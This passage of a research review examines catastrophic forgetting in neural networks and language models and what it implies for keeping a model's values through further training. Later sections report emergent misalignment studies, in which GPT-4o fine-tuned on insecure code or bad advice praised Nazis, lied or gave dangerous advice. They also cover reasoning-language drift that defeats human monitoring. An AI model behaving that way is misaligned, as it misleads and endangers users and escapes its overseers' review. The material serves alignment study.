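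They therefore built a simplified model in which the features from the lower layers stay frozen after the first task and only the final weights learn. The overlap between an old picture and a new one is then the dot product of their features, as it was for the hidden activity of the plants. The two-example rule still applies, with features in place of raw inputs. Overlap is necessary for forgetting, but it isn't sufficient. If the second task repeats the first, the overlap is as large as it can be, but the network has no errors to correct, so it forgets nothing.

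The model attributes the opposite results to whether the network has already learned to represent animals and objects differently. Separating ships from trucks doesn't require that distinction, so in a network trained only on that task, the representations of all pictures overlap. Animals are then a somewhat less similar second task than other objects would be, and somewhat less similar tasks cause more forgetting. A network trained on animals and objects together already represents them differently. New objects then overlap much more with old objects than with old animals, so learning them makes the network forget the old objects more.

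Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by adding a third category, "other", to the first task. They filled it with pictures from classes that neither task used, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar things differently. The network then forgot less when it learned the second task. Similarity therefore depends on the network's training as well as the pictures, so two networks trained differently can forget different amounts after learning the same new task.

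In another experiment, the researchers blended the second task's pictures with the first task's in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst for intermediate blends, which is one of the best-known results on the subject. However, they blended the labels in the same proportions as the pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similar inputs from the effect of similar answers.

A third experiment comes closer to doing so. The network first learned six broad classes, including large carnivores (bears and leopards), medium mammals (foxes and porcupines), small mammals (hamsters and mice), and several kinds of manufactured object. Then the researchers replaced the foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons, and the hamsters and mice with shrews and squirrels. Of the four classes whose pictures had not changed, the network forgot large carnivores most. Raccoons probably look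 more like bears than clocks do to an image network, but the network has to label raccoons and bears differently.

### Reusing old units or recruiting new ones

Frozen features are a useful simplification, but real networks also change their features. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) studies networks that do. A fixed network, the teacher, supplies the right answers, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Each task has its own teacher, so researchers can set the similarity between tasks exactly. The student had two hidden units and each teacher had only one, so the student could have learned both tasks perfectly. It still forgot task A, and it forgot most when the teachers' input weights were moderately similar.

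Similarity also affected how well students learned the new task. Students whose teachers were very similar did better at the start of task B, but many then stopped improving. Students whose teachers were nearly unrelated started worse but mastered the task. A student with random starting weights would have learned task B without trouble, so the earlier learning had held back the students who stopped improving.

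Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the mechanism by following each hidden unit. By the end of task A, one unit has learned the first teacher and the other is almost idle. If the second teacher is unrelated to the first, the student uses the idle unit to learn it and leaves the first unit nearly unchanged. If the two teachers are the same, the student keeps using the first unit, which is already right. If they are moderately similar, the student adjusts the first unit to the new task, because that unit is already partly useful, and makes up the difference with the idle one. Adjusting the first unit destroys the student's performance on task A. The title refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that people who own only a hammer tend to treat everything as a nail.

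A network trained on pictures of clothes showed signs of the same process. Researchers silenced one hidden unit at a time and measured how much the error rose, to see how important each unit was to a task. One or two units mattered far more than the others for the first task, and the more similar the second task was, the more it depended on those same units. In the teacher-student version, moderately similar tasks remained hard even when the student kept training on task A throughout its training on task B. The student did better on both tasks when it was retrained from scratch on the two together.

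This account assumes that the student concentrates task A in a few units and leaves others free, which it doesn't always do. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) shows that this depends on the starting weights. For some starting weights, the student completely reuses its old units at every level of similarity, and forgetting then does not peak at intermediate similarity.

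Both teacher-student studies also give the student separate output weights for each task and tell it which task it is doing, whereas Hiratani's network uses one set of weights for every task. When Lee and colleagues varied the similarity of features and of output weights separately in very wide networks, lasting forgetting was worst when both similarities were moderate. They did not find that similar inputs with different answers were the most harmful case, but their student could store those answers in different output weights, so it never had to overwrite one with the other. A language model uses the same output weights for every request and has to work out from the text what the task is. In this respect Hiratani's network resembles a language model more closely than the student does, though it is linear and the student is not.

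### What a larger model changes

A bigger network has more room to keep tasks apart, but that doesn't always prevent forgetting. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) derived an exact formula for when it does. They studied a linear model trained on two tasks with the same answers. The second task's inputs are the first task's inputs after a random rotation of a fraction α of the dimensions. α ranges from 0, where the tasks are identical, to 1, where the rotation scrambles every dimension.

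Forgetting also depends on how many weights the model has for each independent direction in the data. At one weight per direction, the interpolation threshold, the model can only just fit the data, and forgetting is 2α. In a model with vastly more weights, forgetting is α²(1 − α)². The full formula covers the sizes in between. The table gives forgetting for the least favourable data, averaged over random rotations, on a scale where 1 is the error of a model that always outputs zero.

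| Fraction rotated (α) | 1 weight per direction | 10 weights | 100 weights | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.119 | 0.010 | 0 |

The first few extra weights help a lot at every level of similarity. After that, more weights help only when the tasks are very different. At α = 0.5, going from 10 weights per direction to infinitely many makes no real difference. The peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity appears only in the larger models. At 10 weights per direction, the least similar tasks still cause the most forgetting.

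The angles from the two-example learner explain why. In two dimensions, a random rotation leaves an input about 45° from its original direction on average, which is the most damaging angle. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to 90° apart, so a fully scrambled task does almost no harm. Evron's earlier result about fixed angles, which puts the greatest damage at intermediate similarity, is therefore consistent with the newer result about random rotations, which sometimes puts it at the lowest similarity.

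Goldfarb and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on handwritten digits and letters, shuffling the pixels in a central square of varying size. Networks with layers 400 units wide forgot most when the square was about 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image. In networks with layers of only 20 or 40 units, the peak was less pronounced, and fully shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones. These results broadly agree with the theory, though the pattern is less sharp than it predicts.

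Other results on size are mixed. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the number of weights in three kinds of image network by roughly a factor of ten. The larger networks were better at each task but lost about the same percentage of their accuracy on the first task. Photographs of different animals and vehicles share many features, so these tasks may lie in the middle range where extra weights don't help. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports very little forgetting in large pretrained models that control robots, after reinforcement learning on one task after another. The paper attributes this partly to size, but size alone was not enough, because the model forgot catastrophically when the researchers removed any one of several ingredients.

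None of this shows that size helps when familiar inputs need new answers. Goldfarb and colleagues keep the answers the same throughout. Hiratani's formulas are for a network with far more weights than its tasks require, and they still predict a retention of −1 when the inputs are identical and the answers unrelated. In the two-example learner with conflicting answers, adding a million unused weights would leave every number unchanged. A developer who hopes that a very large language model has enough spare room to keep its values is relying on a result about training that doesn't change the answers to familiar inputs.

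### Learners outside the theory

All the theories above concern networks that imitate given answers. There is much less evidence about learning from rewards, although companies now train language models this way. Graham (2023) looked for a relationship between similarity and forgetting in reward learning in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at University College London that appeared online in 2026. A simple agent learned to cross a map of connected points in as few steps as possible, trained on an altered map, and then returned to the first. In a hundred trials at each of three map sizes, similarity alone had no statistically significant effect on forgetting. On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar maps, lower for moderately similar ones, and higher again for very different ones, roughly the reverse of the usual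 pattern.

This is weak evidence against the theory. The results varied enormously, and few pairs of maps were very similar or very different. Measuring directly how far two maps differ took too much computation, so Graham used an indirect measure. She also defined forgetting as the size of the change in path length, whether the path got longer or shorter, so an agent that found a shorter route after the second map would count as having forgotten. More importantly, the agent stored what it learned in a table, with a separate entry for each action at each point. Two situations either share an entry or have nothing in common, so the partial overlap that produces the peak in the middle for networks cannot arise between entries.

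Interference can also occur without any change to the weights. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) studies models that learn several tasks from examples in a single prompt. Earlier tasks reduced the error on later ones when their rules were similar and increased it when the rules differed. The study measures similarity by the angle between the rules, which reflects how similar the answers are, and its result agrees with the case of conflicting answers above. The paper also argues that interference should dominate in ordinary language tasks because models represent different tasks in nearly perpendicular directions. That inference is doubtful because, if the inputs are nearly perpendicular too, the theories of weight changes predict the opposite, since a learner can then treat each task separately.

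### What this predicts for values

A value shows in how a model acts in particular situations, so the same rule should apply. How much a new task damages a value in a given situation should depend on how much the model's representation of that situation overlaps with the new task's inputs, and on how far the response the task rewards differs from the one the value calls for. The values most at risk are those that apply in the same situations as the new task but call for a different response.

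Suppose a model is trained further on conversations with a shop's customers and rewarded for each sale. When a customer asks whether a product will do a job that it can't do, the honest answer is "no", but "yes" is more likely to earn the reward, so the model's honesty in these conversations should erode quickly. Its patience with rude customers is used in the same conversations but probably helps sales, so it should survive or grow stronger. Sales training should mostly leave alone the model's refusal to explain how to make a poison, because the subject rarely comes up in a shop. The effect on its honesty about medical symptoms is harder to predict, because conversations about symptoms overlap with sales conversations to some unknown extent.

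A model can therefore lose a value in some situations but not others. Its honesty score, averaged over many topics, could fall by only a few points even if it stopped being honest with customers altogether. Cursor's coding model, which learned to ask questions in situations where it used to make edits, fits this prediction, but it is only one case.

If two tasks present identical situations but require incompatible responses, no training method can teach the new response and also preserve the old one, so the developer has to choose between them. Methods that reduce forgetting can only help when the model can tell the situations apart, as the "other" category helped the image networks do.

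The prediction depends on overlap inside the model, which may not match what people consider similar. If researchers judge overlap only after seeing which values changed, they can explain any result, which could make the prediction useless in practice. To test it on a language model, they would have to measure overlap before training and name the values and situations that should be affected. They would also have to include some that people would expect to be affected but that have little measured overlap.

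## The case that stability and transfer can both be had

The two-weight network stopped solving task A after it trained on task B alone, even though weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both. Many researchers take such cases to show that the trade-off comes from naive training and is not inherent in learning. They think a better method can keep old skills and still use them to learn new ones.

Less forgetting alone is weak evidence for this view, since a network that never trains on the new task keeps the old task perfectly. To count as an improvement, a method has to forget less than ordinary training while doing equally well on the new task, or learn the new task better with the same amount of forgetting. Some published comparisons don't check this.

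### Replaying old examples

The simplest remedy, replay, mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training on a new one, so the learner can again roughly measure its errors on the old tasks. In the two-weight network, task B raises the first weight, which pushes the output on task A above 2. A replayed example of task A then lowers both weights, and task B raises the first one again. As these updates repeat, the weights settle at 3 and −1.

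Replay requires the learner to store old data and spend part of its training on it. Chen and colleagues call replay the most direct remedy for forgetting, but they rate its storage needs as the highest of the main methods and note that keeping raw data raises a privacy problem. A company that trained a model can replay its own data, but a customer who fine-tunes the model usually doesn't have that data.

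Replay can also slow new learning. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on three sets of questions about images, one set after another. With SFT, tasks ended on average 4.4 points below their best score. In this test, replay mostly reduced forgetting at the expense of new learning. A replay ratio of 25% cut the average drop to 2.8 points, but accuracy on the last task fell from 67.6% to 64.5%, and the average over all three tasks fell from 70.5% to 69.9%.

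### Penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't need old data while it learns the new task. After task A, it estimates the Fisher information for each weight, a measure of how strongly the network's outputs react to a small change in that weight. During task B, it then minimizes

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

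L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*ᵢ is its value after task A, Fᵢ is its Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that mattered more to task A. The method needs to store only the old weights and the Fisher information for each one.

In the two-weight network this works badly. Both weights matter equally to task A, and F is 1 for each if the loss is half the squared difference between output and target. The second weight stays at 1, and the first ends at (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the first weight ends at 2, so the network outputs 3 on task A instead of 2, and 2 on task B instead of 3. With λ = 3, it ends at 1.5, and the errors are 0.5 on task A and 1.5 on task B. The two errors always add up to 2, so a stronger penalty reduces the error on task A only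 by increasing the error on task B by the same amount.

EWC misses the solution because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. The first weight can rise without harming task A if the second falls by the same amount. The full Fisher information matrix captures this relationship because it has an entry for each pair of weights, and using it would bring the network to 3 and −1. But a model with a billion weights has about a billion billion such entries, so practical methods have to approximate them. EWC does better when some weights hardly matter to the old task, because the new task can use those weights.

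### Separate modules and gates

Giving each task its own weights prevents the new task from overwriting the old one. But a separate pair of weights for task B, starting at zero, would begin with an error of 3 on that task, compared with 2 for the old pair, so the network would lose the head start that task A provides. In Chen's survey, such methods come closest to zero forgetting, but the model grows with each task and transfer weakens.

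In Korte and colleagues' experiments, separate modules reduced interference mainly in rich networks and left little transfer. The codes for tasks A and B lined up when the rules were the same and moved further apart as the rules diverged, a gradation the single network lacked. But each module still had to train its own weights, which presumably limited transfer. The experimenters also sent every input to the right module themselves. A deployed model would have to select the module, and separation doesn't help if it selects the wrong one.

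Gating is a milder form of separation, in which all tasks use the same weights but a cue about the task turns some hidden activity up and some down. Some of the attention layers that Zhang and colleagues tested work this way. Their smallest test had two features, two fingers and two of the four pairings in each training set. After learning the second set, the gated network still got 88.5% right on the first, compared with 67.8% for a plain network and 50.2% for a network whose attention layers joined streams of information without filtering them. None of these networks could do the unseen pairings.

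The choice of training tasks mattered as well as their number. With four features and four fingers, the researchers could choose eight of the sixteen pairings for training in many ways. If colour and shape occur only with the index and middle fingers, and size and orientation only with the other two, the tasks form two groups with no feature or finger in common. Networks generalized and retained better when chains of shared features and fingers connected all the pairings, and networks with attention benefited most.

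### Training gradients to agree

Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, object to remedies that simply reduce sharing. A learner doesn't know what it will have to learn next, and weights that it walls off today might have helped. They define both effects with a single quantity, the dot product of two examples' gradients:

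transfer: ∇Lᵢ · ∇Lⱼ > 0

interference: ∇Lᵢ · ∇Lⱼ < 0

The gradient ∇Lᵢ lists how the error on example i changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, so a small step on example i reduces the error on example j if ∇Lᵢ and ∇Lⱼ point in broadly the same direction, and increases it if they point in broadly opposite directions.

The same two tasks can help each other at one point in training and interfere at another. When both weights of the two-weight network are 0, the gradients are (−2, −2) for task A and (−3, 0) for task B. Their dot product is 6, so learning either task helps with the other. Suppose the network then learns task A and takes a first step on task B, which moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.4, 1). The gradients are now (0.4, 0.4) and (−1.6, 0), with a dot product of −0.64, so the tasks interfere. This supports the view that interference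 depends on the path training takes as well as on the tasks.

Riemer and colleagues therefore want to minimize

Lᵢ + Lⱼ − α × (∇Lᵢ · ∇Lⱼ)

over random pairs of examples. The last term rewards the network for finding weights at which the examples agree, and α sets how much this counts. Optimizing it directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive. Their algorithm, meta-experience replay, approximates it with a small store of old examples. For each new example, it takes a series of small steps on that example and some stored ones, one at a time, and then moves the original weights only part of the way to where the series ended. Each step starts from weights that the previous examples have just changed, so the series carries information about how the examples affect each other. Averaged over random orders, it favours weights where their gradients agree.

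In Riemer's tests, the method beat earlier ones, and its lead grew when the tasks changed more often or when it stored fewer examples. But it still needs stored examples and many updates for each new example, and it cannot help when identical inputs require opposite answers.

### The order of practice

Randomly mixing tasks during training is the standard way to reduce forgetting in networks, but people often learn better when tasks are taught in separate blocks. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Timo Flesch and colleagues asked volunteers to learn which trees would grow in each of two gardens. In one garden the answer depended on how leafy a tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. Some people practised one garden for a long block and then the other, while others switched between them at random. On a final test that mixed the gardens and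 gave no feedback, people did better if they had practised in blocks, whereas ordinary networks did better after random mixing.

*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reproduces the human pattern in a network with two additions. The first strengthens the connections between a task's cue and the hidden units useful for that task, which creates gates that protect what was learned in the first block. The second makes the cue fade slowly, so when tasks switch randomly, some of the previous task's cue carries over into the next trial and blurs the two tasks. In this model, people's advantage comes from gating, which has time to develop when tasks are learned in blocks.

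Training in blocks also helped with stories. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, participants read 200 short stories and repeatedly predicted what would happen next. The events followed one of two patterns, depending on which café the character entered, but participants weren't told this. They learned the patterns better in blocks, although models that store everything they learn in one place predicted that blocks would cause interference.

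The benefit depends on how similar the tasks are. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025) taught people a spatial task and a conceptual task with either similar or different underlying structures. When the structures were similar, mixing the tasks made learning harder, while teaching them in blocks improved performance and helped people carry over what they had learned. This advantage appeared only in people who learned the conceptual task first. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects*, a simulation study, suggests that short alternating sessions could produce more stable memories than long blocks. The right schedule seems to depend on the learner and the tasks, so a developer can't simply copy the one that suits people.

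### Learning from a model's own answers

The most important recent evidence for this view comes from language models. Unlike SFT, on-policy learning trains a model on answers it has just produced. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with SFT and dozens with GRPO, varying the settings, and compared the best scores each method could reach on old benchmarks at the same level of success on the new task. As GRPO's models improved at the new task, their old scores hardly changed. SFT's models lost old skills,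 most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Because the methods were compared at equal success on the new task, the difference can't be explained by GRPO's models learning less.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that on-policy learning finds solutions close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task's prompts. They studied this in a small network trained to respond to a picture of a digit with any even digit if the picture was even, and any odd digit if it was odd. Suppose that, given a picture of a 4, the network outputs "4" 50% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and "7" otherwise. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and, in the ideal case, keeps the right ones in their old proportions, 5 to 1. The new model's divergence from the old is then log(1/0.6), or 0.51. SFT might instead use "2" as the label for every such picture, which is just as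 correct, but the divergence would then be log(1/0.1), or 2.3. They proved, for simple rewards and under idealized conditions, that this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution the network can represent.

In the small network, a curve based on KL divergence averaged over the old model's answers explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. Averaging over the new model's answers, as in the figures above, explained 93%. The total size of the weight changes explained 34%, or 58% when the changes were weighted by Fisher information, roughly as EWC does. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

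Shenfeld and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether staying close to the original model prevents forgetting or merely correlates with it. First, they gave SFT the labels that solve the task with the least possible divergence from the original model, and it forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Then they varied the answers the model learned from. A method that imitated only the model's own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, retained about as much as GRPO, while one that used both right and wrong answers from other sources forgot about as much as SFT. Training toward a target near the model's existing behaviour therefore seems to protect old skills, and SFT can do this too if someone can find the right examples. The researchers don't know why divergence on the new task's prompts predicts forgetting on other tasks, and they tested only models of moderate size.

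Lai and colleagues found a similar difference over a longer sequence. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on seven sets of questions about images. The table gives its percentage accuracy after training on all seven.

| | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| PathVQA (medical images) | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
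| Average change from each task's best score | – | −10.4 | −2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, not trained) | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 |

Part of GRPO's advantage here may come from learning less. It gained about 20 points on the medical images, while SFT gained 40. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also a tenth of SFT's. Unlike *RL's Razor*, the experiment didn't compare the two methods at equal levels of new learning. GRPO still finished with the higher average, so it did more than preserve what the model already knew.

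The mechanism that Lai and colleagues propose also limits what GRPO can learn. If all of a model's answers to a prompt earn the same reward, none is above average and the weights don't change. This prevents large, disruptive updates on questions the model can't yet answer, but it also keeps the model from learning from them. SFT does learn from them, which helps explain both its larger gain on the medical images and its greater forgetting. Removing the explicit penalty on KL divergence barely changed the average over the seven tasks, which was 59.5% without it, so the penalty was not the main protection against forgetting. Training without it did become unstable, however, and the researchers had to restart it several times.

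### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but for many skills only examples are available. Self-distillation is meant to give the benefits of on-policy learning from examples alone. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and an expert's answer, while the student is given only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The teacher solved all the tool-use problems when given the expert's answer, up from 42% without it. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, about half that of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (1.26).

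A model that learned three skills in sequence this way kept the earlier ones, while the SFT version lost each skill once it moved on to the next. The method was also used to teach a model facts about natural disasters in 2025. On questions that depended on these facts without asking for them directly, the model scored 98%, against 80% with SFT, so the method improved generalization as well as retention. However, training took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The method did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-weight model, which was too poor at learning from the example in its prompt to be a good teacher. It also struggled to teach a fundamentally different way of answering, such as explicit step-by-step reasoning.

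A much larger comparison supports the gain in retention but not the claim that the method also learns more. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,200 training runs with 20 versions of self-distillation, on two models and five tasks. At the same level of new learning, 17 of the 20 versions retained more than SFT on one model, and 14 did on the other. SFT could usually learn the most, but its forgetting was 3 to 21 points worse in those cases. The best way to protect old skills therefore depends on how much new learning the developer needs.

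Some gains come with almost no forgetting. One task required arithmetic in base nine, where 7 + 5 is 13. When the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, accuracy on this task rose by 42 points in one model, while the general benchmarks fell by only 0.6. Retention was also almost the same whether the student or the teacher wrote the practice answers. This fits the KL explanation better than the idea that a model must practise on its own answers, because the teacher is nearly the same model as the student.

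In the base-nine experiment, Zuin's prompts don't mention the base, so a model that learns to answer them in base nine has stopped answering them in base ten. The retention score comes from five general benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, so it can stay high even when the model loses the one habit that the new task contradicts. To find out whether a model kept a particular disposition, a developer has to test that disposition.

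Self-distillation can also fail over a sequence of tasks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared GRPO with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), whose teacher sees a solution or feedback on the student's attempt. After training on mathematics alone, SDPO solved 56% of problems from a hard competition, against 45% for GRPO and 33% before training. The researchers then trained the models on science, tool use and coding. At the end, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34% and its tool-use score to 10%, below the original model's 49% in tool use. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. When SDPO's teacher followed the student more quickly, the model collapsed after the third task.

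*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reports by contrast that SDPO balances learning and forgetting better than GRPO. That result comes from training on coding, where the two papers largely agree. In Wang's results after training on coding alone, SDPO with a fixed teacher beat GRPO on six of the eight benchmarks from other fields. It did worse after training on mathematics, when its score on logic puzzles fell from 82% to 75% while GRPO's stayed at 81%.

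Wang and colleagues explain the extra forgetting with the same KL argument. A reward for correct answers changes only how often the model succeeds. A teacher given a particular solution also passes on that solution's approach, format and quirks, which moves the student further than success requires. They proved that the teacher's target is at least as far from the original model as the closest model with the same success rate, and usually further. Some of this extra change can be undone. When they halved the change in the weights and kept only its strongest directions, the logic score recovered to 79% and the mathematics score was still 50%, higher than GRPO's. This was a better compromise than either method reached alone, and it required no old data.

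### When reinforcement learning changes a model more

Staying close to the original model protects old skills only if there is a solution to the new task close to that model. If a model already gets a task right 60% of the time, it can become perfect with a divergence of 0.51, as in the digit example. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, even the closest perfect solution has a divergence of log(1000), or 6.9. Reinforcement learning should therefore lose some of its advantage when a model learns new abilities.

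Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found this for the language in which models reason. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing keeps the wording close to ordinary language. A mild example of drift, from a page that translates the style of Anthropic's models into plain English, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Stronger drift can make the reasoning unreadable, so people can no longer monitor the model by reading it.

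The researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with five runs each of RLVR and SFT. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at different points and had other models predict the answer from what remained. In two of the models, Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT. Differences in new learning can't explain this, because the researchers also compared versions with nearly equal accuracy. Even other runs of the same model, trained in the same way, were worse at predicting answers from the RLVR reasoning, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

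The third model, Qwen, showed almost no difference. Before training, it could already produce a correct answer to about 61% of the problems, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. It often kept writing after the answer, though, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when RLVR has to create a new ability, but not when it brings out an existing one. Three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence for that rule, but the rule fits the KL account.

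SFT had an advantage in this comparison because its training examples contained worked solutions in ordinary language. It therefore trained the model on what the test measured, while RLVR gave the model no feedback on wording. The experiment shows that RLVR, though known for retaining old skills, can still change a behaviour that its reward ignores, but it doesn't show that SFT retains more in general.

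Sullivan and Koller also proved that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they infer that a model may be unable to keep its reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because its measure of drift is the model's divergence from human language, including the final answers. This divergence grows without limit as a model becomes certain of the right answer, even if its reasoning stays the same. It also grows slowly. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, the answers alone contribute a divergence of 0.37 for a model that is right 99.9% of the time, and about 1.06 for one that errs once in a million. The training of DeepSeek-R1 gives more direct evidence of a performance loss. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers found that penalizing the mixture of English and Chinese in the model's reasoning made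 it more readable but lowered the model's performance.

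## The case that values are especially exposed because they are shared so widely

Methods that keep a model close to its starting point protect much of what it has learned, but most of the evidence comes from tests of knowledge and skill. Values may be harder to protect because they have to apply so widely. Developers can't train a model on every situation in which it might lie, so honesty is useful only if it extends to situations the model has never met. The model probably relies on a shared representation of honesty across these situations, so training in one may change its behaviour in many others.

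On this view, values are at risk from transfer as well as interference. A model that learns to cut corners in one kind of work may start to do so in others, just as it would apply a useful lesson elsewhere.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect of this kind, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. They named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users had not asked for and were not told about. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

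The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 preregistered questions the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate. A second model judged the answers, and only those that were both coherent and clearly misaligned counted.

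Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the two controls in *Conditional misalignment*. One model learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests were for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The first control shows that training on code isn't enough to cause the effect. The second suggests that the model responds to what the code implies about its author, since only the apparent intention had changed.

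Later results make the role of apparent intention less certain than the second control suggested. When Dubiński and colleagues added a similar note about preparing a class to the test questions, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion weights. The educational versions gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time and the insecure ones 1.8 to 5.2%, which if anything reverses the original order. The effect is weak in a model of this size, so this result doesn't refute the one for GPT-4o.

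*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect outside code, after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and mathematics. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, so the effect can occur without the model imitating bad examples written by someone else.

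To find out why fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice affects a model's other behavior, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and it became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. In this account, fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character because that makes the rewarded answers more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

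### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and leave everything else unchanged. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why it usually doesn't. They trained narrowly misaligned models by adding a penalty to the usual fine-tuning error. In simplified form, training minimized

error on the harmful examples + β × KL divergence from the original model on other topics

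where β sets the strength of the penalty. A model could now reduce the first term by giving bad medical advice, but paid a price if its answers on other subjects changed. The narrow solution therefore exists, and training can find it with this extra pressure.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow solution with the general one that ordinary fine-tuning finds. The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it had lower error on the harmful examples for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, meaning that it was better at keeping that error low when the researchers disturbed it with random noise. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) mentions a third difference, that the general solution has more influence on the kind of text used in pretraining. This suggests that it uses a distinction the model already had.

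A learner with two weights illustrates why breadth might be efficient. Its output measures how harmful its advice is. Its first input is 1 for every request, and its second is 0.5 for medical requests and 0 for all others. It is trained to output 1 on medical requests. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The output is then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 on medical requests, but it is 0.8 on all other requests.

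A penalty on changes to the other answers would instead lead to weights of 0 and 2, which confine the harm to medicine. This narrow solution is a distance of 2 from the starting point, compared with 0.89 for the broad solution. If the narrow change were shrunk to a length of 0.89, it would produce an output of only 0.45 on medical requests, so it is less efficient. It is also less stable if the noise grows in proportion to the size of the change. The narrow solution requires a larger change because the second input, which marks a request as medical, is weak. If that input were 2 instead of 0.5, gradient descent would reach weights of 0.2 and 0.4 without any penalty, and the output on other requests would be only 0.2.

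This is only an illustration, but results from a large model are consistent with it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the updates rose and fell during training. They found no run that learned the advice equally well and stayed substantially better aligned on other topics. They didn't add a penalty for changes on those topics, so their result doesn't conflict with Soligo's. It suggests that a developer is unlikely to find the narrow solution by accident.

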